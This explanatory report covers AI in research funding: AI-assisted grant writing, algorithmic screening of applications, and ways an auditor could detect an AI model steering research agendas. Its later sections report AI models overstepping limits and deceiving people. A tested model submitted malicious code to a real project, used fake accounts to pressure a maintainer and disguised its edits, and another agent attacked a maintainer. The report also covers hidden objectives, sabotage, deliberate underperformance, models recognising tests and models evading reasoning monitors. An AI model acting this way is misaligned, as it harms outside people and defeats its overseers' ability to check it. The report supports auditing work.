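The team estimated AI use from the wording of the abstracts. For each agency, it took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had an OpenAI model reduce each one to bullet points and then expand those into a full text. It then compared how often particular words appeared in the human and AI versions. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 4% of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.3% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, AI probably wrote or revised about 10% of those sentences, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. The team used many words at once and found the percentage that best fit them all.

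Estimated AI use was flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Applicants seemed to split into two groups. Many abstracts had almost no sign of AI, while in others estimated use clustered at around 10% to 15% of sentences.

To measure how unusual each project was, the team used software to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100. The table compares grants at the 75th percentile of AI use with grants at the 25th.

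| Outcome with higher AI use | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 places lower | About 5 places lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Papers from a funded project | About 5% more | No significant difference |
| Papers among the 5% most cited in their field | No significant difference | No significant difference |

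The confidential proposals also became less distinctive as AI use rose, so reviewers' choices do not fully explain the pattern. A move of four or five places is small for one project but could matter if thousands of applicants move in the same direction.

It isn't clear why AI use was associated with success at one agency and not the other. Qian told Northwestern University that his team could only speculate, but that NIH reviewers might favour safe projects that are sure to produce papers. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the difference persisted when the team looked only at biomedical research, so subject alone doesn't explain it.

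### What the comparison leaves open

Qian's team compared proposals by the same scientist, so lasting differences in talent or style can't explain the results. But scientists chose when to use AI. A scientist might let AI draft a routine follow-up study and write up an unusual idea by hand. The routine proposal would then be closer to earlier awards, and perhaps more likely to win funding, even if AI affected neither its content nor its chances. Scientists might also use AI more when they revise a rejected proposal, and the revision could do better because of the reviewers' advice.

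The Northwestern Innovation Institute says that when the researchers had AI rewrite existing abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' positions barely moved. So the AI-assisted proposals contained more conventional ideas, not just more conventional wording. But we can't tell from this whether AI suggested those ideas or whether scientists already had them when they turned to AI.

The estimates of AI use also have limits. The detector would miss a scientist who got an idea from a chatbot but wrote the abstract alone. The team trained it on text from GPT-3.5, an early model, and text from newer models may differ. The result on funding success comes from only two universities, and the projects had at most about three years to produce highly cited papers.

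So far, there is good evidence that AI-assisted proposals are more conventional, but much weaker evidence that AI made them so. A funder could settle the main question, whether AI is the cause, by offering an AI writing tool to a random half of its applicants and comparing what the two halves propose.

### A flood of applications

AI-assisted writing is also common outside the United States. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a European Commission working paper, examined companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. It found signs of AI in about 40% of the abstracts by the end of its study period, which SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* gives as 2021 to 2024.

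In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), an Australian researcher described how easy it has become to write a grant application with AI. The researcher gave an OpenAI writing tool the funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of an old proposal that had failed. After two hours and about twenty more prompts, the new application was nearly finished, with "little intellectual input" from the researcher.

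Funders' rules on AI use in grant applications vary. Since July 2025 the NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, while the NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use but doesn't require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The penalties in UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* include an indefinite ban on applying.

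The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and were 57% above the 2022 level by 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. AI probably explains some of this, but money is also scarcer (Salmon, 2026, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*). At UKRI, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Those figures imply that an average application's chance of success fell by about 70%, which would push scientists to apply more often even without AI.

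AI agents could make the problem much worse. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, warns in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) that agents can write and submit applications, so each additional one takes almost no effort. A university would still have to sign for any money, as it does with foundation grants. Rees also expects weak proposals to become well written, which would make excellent ideas harder to pick out. He opposes a ban because AI detectors wrongly flag too many people.

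Some funders have responded by limiting who can apply. The European Research Council tightened its rules on resubmitting failed proposals. According to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule*, scientists protesting the change suggested that panels read two-page outlines first. UKRI plans to use caps more, including limits on how many applications each university may submit. Salmon cites a review's warning that universities may be worse than funders at choosing among proposals. Caps would also make topic shifts harder to trace, because the funder would have no record of the proposals a university holds back.

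### How funders use AI

The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI to screen applications to its main biomedical programme, which offers grants of up to €1 million. It trained three algorithms on successful applications from earlier years. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, an extract from a Nature article, gives the foundation's figures for 2025. The algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers put 46 of them back into consideration, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 applications, and 34 won funding.

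The reviewers overruled the algorithms 38% of the time, so they did more than approve a list. But nobody knows how the 76 rejected proposals would have fared. If they had been of average quality, about four would have won funding. The foundation could measure its mistakes by sending a few flagged proposals to specialists without telling them which ones had been flagged. The consultancy Technopolis Group cites evidence from a national programme in India that automated screening can wrongly exclude promising work.

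CRANE gave its AI tool more power, although its applicants had little reason to expect this. In its call document, CRANE (2026) said that it might use AI "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. But the tool rejected half of the proposals first, and the panel could rank only the rest.

AI scores, at least from small models, are not yet a good substitute for a panel's judgement. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* tested six freely available models on 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, close to the 0.24 between reviewers. Their correlation with panel members' scores was 0.14, well below the 0.38 between panel members. All six models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these figures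 probably understate what a funder could now achieve.

Other funders are more cautious. UKRI, which wants to halve its processing times by 2031, has made data on up to 2,000 proposals available for research on AI review. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a year-long project that tests AI as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer, a summariser of other reviews, and a set of specialists that each score one criterion. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and to analyse their reports, but not to judge merit. Even matching could affect the research agenda if the software tended to send proposals on one topic to that topic's harshest critics. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for funders, also covers a Norwegian project that uses AI to assess how research affects society.

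The ERC bars reviewers from using AI to summarise a proposal, but lets them use it to look up the proposal's topic if they check what they find. An AI that made the topic sound exhausted could still lower the proposal's score without access to the proposal.

Officials have also used AI to cancel grants. In 2025, staff from the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency gave ChatGPT short descriptions of National Endowment for the Humanities grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants that April. The officials had chosen the criterion themselves. Their instructions to ChatGPT became public through a lawsuit by scholarly associations.

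No research funder appears to have given a model full control of its budget. One of the nearest examples is the Climate Solutions Catalyst at Imperial College London. People run the scheme, using AI to find promising climate research and then offering the scientists £35,000 each without an application. According to *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, one scientist was puzzled by the emailed offer and accepted only after meeting the team. Supporters think such tools could help researchers who would never have looked for commercial backing, while critics worry about bias and confidentiality.

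A scheme without applicants has no rejected applications for an investigator to study. But if the team kept the AI's full ranking, an investigator could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, as the Dutch study did.

### Genesis and the choice of questions

Governments are also changing research agendas by paying for AI itself. The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025, aims to double American scientific productivity within ten years by connecting AI systems with the Energy Department's supercomputers and laboratories. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the mission in July 2026. Kovac reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so at least some of it could have paid for other science.

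Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that such programmes concentrate the agenda. Thousands of scientists following their own curiosity have made discoveries that no planner would have ordered, such as penicillin. A few politicians and companies chose Genesis's priorities, which include energy, materials and biotechnology but not climate science. Jeannot expects questions outside the programme to become slower to answer and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids them. Private partners also have an interest in problems that suit their computers.

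He also takes the case for these programmes seriously. A model that has read the literature of every field can connect ideas that specialists would keep apart, and many copies can explore different hypotheses at once. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. AI can therefore lead researchers to unusual ideas as well as familiar ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complains that too few proposals aim for a breakthrough. Programmes like Genesis might help produce more of them, though the Northwestern results suggest that AI-written applications might not.

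Jeannot describes Genesis as costing tens of billions of dollars, but the July commitments would be about 2.5% of one year's federal research and development budget. *Trump Shifts Research Funds to AI* (Political Wire, 2026) puts that budget at roughly $200 billion. The White House has also issued guidance meant to influence the whole budget, and the effect of that guidance could be much larger than that of Genesis. None of this is steering, because the government has announced it all publicly and anyone can see that climate science is missing.

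### Shifts that nobody intended

These influences make a change in topic share weaker evidence of steering. In the example of a field with 1,000 papers a year, a hidden principal raised its favoured topic's share from 30% to 31% by funding 50 papers. If AI writing tools led one in twenty of the scientists working on other topics to switch to that one, its share would rise from 30% to 33.5%, an increase more than three times the principal's, without anyone planning it. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, because Qian's team measured distance from earlier awards rather than movement between topics.

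Rejections can have the same effect. An algorithm trained on past winners, like La Caixa's, could reject proposals on little-studied topics, such as Trattner and LaRosa's small language, more consistently than a panel whose members disagree.

The direction of a shift in research topics may help to explain it. Qian's team found that AI-assisted proposals were closer to what the same agency had recently funded. If AI writing has only this effect, applicants to the NIH and the NSF should drift towards different topics, because the two agencies have funded different work. A principal with one aim would be more likely to move both sets of applicants towards the same topic. Genesis would also do this, so an investigator should check published priorities before suspecting a hidden aim. Comparing the agencies would help little if the principal's favourite topic were already popular at both.

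### One model, many funders

Several funders that develop the same unusual preference may have a single principal behind them, as the CIA's foundations did. But funders that have never exchanged money or spoken to one another could also develop the same preference by scoring applications with the same AI model. If the model slightly undervalued a topic, applications on that topic would be less likely to be funded by any of them, and an investigator who searched their accounts for a common payer would find nothing.

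Jeannot similarly argues that scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they have different training and equipment, while AI systems built on the same model may share blind spots. Rees expects something like this in grant competitions if agents write the proposals and similar agents review them. Using models from different companies might not prevent it, since the AI reviewers in the physics experiment favoured AI-written proposals regardless of which developer's model wrote them.

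It isn't clear how many funders use the same model today. La Caixa trained its algorithms on its own past awards, so their biases may differ from those of an ordinary chatbot. Reviewers who consult a chatbot without disclosing it could also introduce a shared bias, and their funders would have no record of the chatbot's use.

Pooling awards from funders that share a model would make such a bias much easier to detect. Suppose each funder makes 200 awards a year, and an AI scorer raises one topic's share from 30% to 33%. For a single funder, the standard error of the year-to-year change is about 4.6 percentage points, so the rise would look like chance. For 20 funders together, it is about 1 point, so the rise is nearly three standard errors. The investigator would also want to compare these funders with others that didn't use the model, in case the topic was growing everywhere. That comparison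 adds uncertainty, so an equally clear result would require about 40 funders in each group.

If funders started using the model in different years and the topic became more common at each one soon afterwards, a general trend in research would be a poor explanation. A change when the developer released a new version would also suggest that the model was responsible. Neither pattern would show whether the bias was an accident of training or something the system pursued on purpose. An investigator would have to test the model itself to examine that.

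These comparisons require funders to record which model they used, when, what instructions they gave it and how it scored each application. Contracts and invoices might identify the supplier, but probably not the model version or the instructions. CRANE has promised to keep a record of its decisions until March 2030, but it didn't say whether the record includes the AI's scores.

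## Testing the AI system itself

If several funders that use the same AI model all start to favour one topic, an investigator has to examine the model to find out why. An auditor with access to the model can give it the same decision a thousand times under slightly different conditions, which nobody could do with Coca-Cola's decision to fund the Global Energy Balance Network. The auditor may also be able to read the model's written reasoning and search the model for hidden aims. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from tests unrelated to research funding.

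### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks. It gave each model a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on, so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

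In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can propose a change and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents working on the same task found and used them.

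A maintainer is a little like a grant panel, since both decide which proposals go ahead and invented supporters could mislead either. But Mythos 5's behaviour was very far from a lasting funding campaign. It lasted from 25 to 28 July, was aimed at a goal AISI had set, and didn't require an organisation with trustees and a bank account. To steer a scientific field, an AI would have to pursue an aim of its own for years.

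The incident is still worrying because nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, although nobody told it not to, either. In some runs, an error in the instructions led it to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but it also went beyond the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. At least one similar case has occurred outside testing. Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to make him change his mind.

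AISI noticed its own incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the alarm responded to unusual traffic rather than to the deception, so a polite email from a foundation to a scientist would not have set it off. AISI had no monitoring designed for watching this kind of test as it ran, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since added some.

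### Replaying the decision

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it took them for part of the simulation. UK AISI published a summary of its investigation in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model from just before it submitted the malicious code, giving it different information.

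They could do this because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The team edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue. Another program simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

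Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Yet when the team stopped and asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The team then added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the summary. This usually stopped the attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A simple misunderstanding about who was real can't explain these results.

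An investigator could ask a grant-scoring system whether it prefers some topics to others and get a reasonable answer that had little to do with its scores. A better test would be to take an application the system had rejected, change one fact and run the decision again. A human panel can't be tested this way, because its members would remember the first application.

The team also built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did. GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned activities included creating fake identities, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Mythos 5.1, the next version of Anthropic's model, tried to deliver malicious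 code in only 0.3% of runs. An auditor who tested the wrong version of a model could therefore badly misjudge its behavior.

### Reading the logs

The replays depended on logs, which record a model's actions and often the reasoning it wrote while working. Many AI models write out their reasoning for every difficult task, so their logs, if someone keeps them, could contain more about why a model did something than any company's files contain about the company's own reasons.

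Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Many human programmers use such tools, so the file was no evidence either way. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave when questioned. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks the motive was probably to finish the task.

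Investigators could look for the same lopsidedness in a funder's logs. Suppose a model often called proposals on one topic "not feasible" when they were as feasible as the others. Any one of these comments might be an honest mistake, but chance would be a poor explanation if nearly all the mistakes counted against that topic.

Logs may also contain nothing about the question an investigator is trying to answer. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

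Developers can search their logs on a much larger scale than historians could search the tobacco industry's documents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. AISI has also reviewed about 40,000 of its old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

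These searches were much easier than a search for steering would be. A break-in leaves web addresses and commands that a program can look for, but a mild preference for one research topic might not be visible in any single transcript. Anthropic was also searching its own records for its model's misconduct, and outsiders had to trust that it had looked in the right places. So Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and permission to interview staff about confidential matters. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

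Even complete records can be hard to interpret. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert complete ten research projects honestly and then produce twelve sabotaged versions. They gave 25 auditors AI assistance and up to 90 minutes per record. Given a sabotaged record and an honest one, the auditors would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious only 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The best AI auditors reached about 74%.

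The auditors had instructions not to count the choice of research question as sabotage. That made sense for an experiment about faulty results, but an AI could steer an agenda entirely through the choice of questions, and every project in its records might still be sound.

### Audits for a concealed objective

An auditor can check a model for a hidden aim by questioning it, inspecting its internal workings and searching its training data, instead of reading its past work. The best-known experiment on this is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues.

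Marks's team began by giving a model a secret objective. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. The team invented about fifty flaws in such programs, including a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited some flaws that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, beyond exploiting the specific flaws it had been trained to exploit.

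Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed to find it. Four teams are too few to tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment from 2025 in which auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

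The three successes also depended partly on how Marks's team created the objective. The training data included documents describing the reward model's flaws, which auditors could find. If a model developed a preference among research topics by accident, there might be no document describing it.

*AuditBench* tests auditing methods on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 14 hidden behaviours to four copies of a freely available model, using two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the copy not to confess, for a total of 56 models. One behaviour, "secret loyalty", was subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when someone mentioned specific laws. Both are fairly close to what an investigator would look for in a model that advised a research funder.

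An AI agent audited the models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Access or type of model | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which had the model complete many passages of text | 58.0% |
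| Average across tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall than tools that prompted it in unusual ways. The result from Marks's team seems to conflict with this, perhaps because their successful auditors could also search the training data. The auditor in *AuditBench* was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one would probably do better. But Sheshadri's team warn that behaviours researchers instil on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise more gradually in training.

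In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation because it had no reason to claim to work there. When a different tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one copy of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A grant-scoring model might similarly favour a topic only in applications from a certain country or field, and an auditor who never tried that combination would miss this.

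### What AI reviewers prefer

An auditor can find out whether a model favours certain proposals by giving it proposals and seeing which it chooses, without having to discover its aims. Researchers have done this in several experiments, mostly by changing the author or the writing style.

In the physics experiment, for example, AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point higher. Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues reported a similar preference in PNAS in 2025. They asked language models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by an AI. The items included consumer products and scientific papers, with abstracts serving as the papers' descriptions. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. The comparison with people is important because the AI's descriptions might simply have been better.

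Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested a language model for bias towards authors. They varied the authors' names and universities on economics papers and had the model evaluate more than 9,000 versions. The model distinguished stronger papers from weaker ones, but it also favoured famous economists, prominent universities and men. The quality of the research can't explain this bias, because the text of each paper stayed the same when the name on it changed.

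These experiments show that AI reviewers can have consistent preferences that nobody asked for, but not that they prefer some research questions over others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports a possible sign of such a preference. Two of the four models that AISI tested as research assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research. However, a funder would soon notice if its software kept refusing to read certain applications, but not if it scored them slightly lower.

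### A paired-proposal test

An auditor can look for such a preference with a paired-proposal test, which gives an evaluator two proposals that differ only in topic. Suppose the auditor is worried that a model favours research on gamblers' personal traits over research on the design of the games. The auditor writes a proposal on each topic, with the same budget, methods, team and preliminary results. The model scores each proposal in a separate session, with the funder's usual instructions, so that it never sees the two side by side. The auditor repeats this with many other pairs.

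Here is a possible result for 1,000 pairs:

| The model's decision | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Funds both proposals | 200 |
| Funds only the proposal on topic A | 125 |
| Funds only the proposal on topic B | 75 |
| Funds neither | 600 |

The model has funded 32.5% of the proposals on topic A and 27.5% of those on topic B, a gap of five percentage points. Only the 200 pairs in which it treated the two proposals differently tell us anything about its preference. If it had none, each of the 200 would be equally likely to go either way. With *a* pairs that favour A, *b* that favour B and *n* pairs in total, the gap and its standard error are:

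gap = (*a* − *b*) / *n* = (125 − 75) / 1,000 = 5 points

standard error = √(*a* + *b*) / *n* = √200 / 1,000 ≈ 1.4 points

The gap is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 2,000 tests.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had used 1,000 unrelated proposals on each topic and got the same success rates, the standard error would have been about 2 points and the gap only 2.4 standard errors. An equally clear result would have required about 2,100 proposals on each topic. Even then, the gap might have arisen just because the proposals on one topic were better.

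The auditor can run this test before the funder makes any grants and can always collect more data, which is its main advantage over counting publications. If the model treated the proposals differently in 20% of pairs, the auditor would need about 18,000 pairs to detect a preference of one percentage point at three standard errors. With two readings per pair at ten cents each, that would cost $3,600. In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 papers a year, a one-point shift took decades of publications to detect.

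Being able to collect data easily also helps when the auditor doesn't know which topics to suspect. Fifty topics make 1,225 possible comparisons. If the model were neutral and the auditor investigated every gap of two standard errors or more, there would be about 56 false alarms. With a threshold of 3.5 standard errors, there would be fewer than one on average. The auditor could then check any suspicious result with new pairs, whereas an investigator studying a foundation's past awards can't generate more awards to test.

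The pairs also have to come from many different proposals. If the auditor made all thousand pairs from 20 original proposals, the model might be reacting to something peculiar in a few of them. Scoring one pair a thousand times would mostly measure how consistently the model scores that pair.

### From a preference to a purpose

A five-point gap would show that the model favoured topic A, but there could be innocent reasons, because it is hard to change only the topic of a proposal. Scientists may need a company's help to study how its games work, as with social media algorithms, so a sensible reviewer might consider a project on games riskier. The auditor could give a sample of the pairs to human experts and see whether they had the same preference. If they did, the model might have learned a judgement or a prejudice that is common in the profession.

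The funder's own instructions could also be responsible for the gap. An auditor could check by rerunning the same pairs without them. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest the instructions caused it, and if it remained, the cause would more likely be the model or the way the auditor had written the proposals.

Telling an accidental bias from steering is harder, but an auditor could adapt the replay method to try. The auditor could tell the model in one version that its scores will decide the awards, and in another that the funder will discard them. An accidental bias should be about the same in both. A model that was trying to change the agenda would have less reason to favour topic A when the scores didn't count.

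Suppose the split was 125 to 75 when the scores counted and 102 to 98 when they didn't. The gap would have fallen from 5 points to 0.4, with a standard error of about 2 points. That is a drop of 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. To reach 3.5 standard errors, the auditor would need about 2,300 pairs in each version. Even a clear result could have other explanations, since a model might apply its training more carefully when it believed a decision was real. The model might also not believe what the auditor told it.

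The model's written reasoning might help to decide between these explanations, but it may not give the real cause of a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model's written notes left out reasoning it had done internally. Järviniemi and colleagues say they relied heavily on the written reasoning of the models they studied and had no clear way to verify it. Some models are also getting better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, so a log with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence of innocence.

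### Access to the right model

All of these methods require access to the model that made the decisions. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 models from one that anyone could download, and an auditor who tested only the original would have learned nothing about the behaviours hidden in the modified versions. A funder's version may likewise have had extra training, and its instructions can change how it scores proposals. Developers also retire old models, so unless someone keeps a copy, an investigator in 2032 may be unable to rerun a decision from 2026.

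A funder that uses an AI to assess proposals at least knows which company supplied it. The funder could let an auditor run paired proposals through the same system without revealing anything about real applicants. An audit of the model's internal workings would also need the developer's cooperation. AISI's team could read the models' full reasoning, whereas developers often show customers only a summary or nothing at all. A court might be able to order a developer to hand over its logs, but an order to let an outsider experiment on its model would be more unusual.

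If an AI were paying scientists through a foundation, investigators might not know which model to test. They would first have to trace the payments or the foundation's emails to a computer or account. The model there might be a private copy that its developer had never examined. Testing the public version of every leading model wouldn't help much, because a model that scored proposals fairly for an auditor might still pursue a particular aim when given money, a long-term task and different instructions.

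### Models that notice tests

A test can mislead if the model recognises it. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often but suspected a test much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

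The trend seems to be continuing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

This may be less of a problem for paired proposals than for simulated hacking. AISI had to imitate large parts of the internet, and a model could find a mistake in the imitation. A grant proposal is only a document, and the auditor can create test proposals by changing the topic of real past applications. The model would read them one at a time, as it does in ordinary use, and most of the text would be genuine.

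Auditors can also compare the test results with the funder's real decisions. If the model showed no preference between the gambling topics in 1,000 pairs, but proposals on gamblers' traits began to do better than similar ones on game design soon after the funder adopted it, the test would have missed something, and the auditor would have reason to examine the real applications and the instructions and exact model version used to score them.
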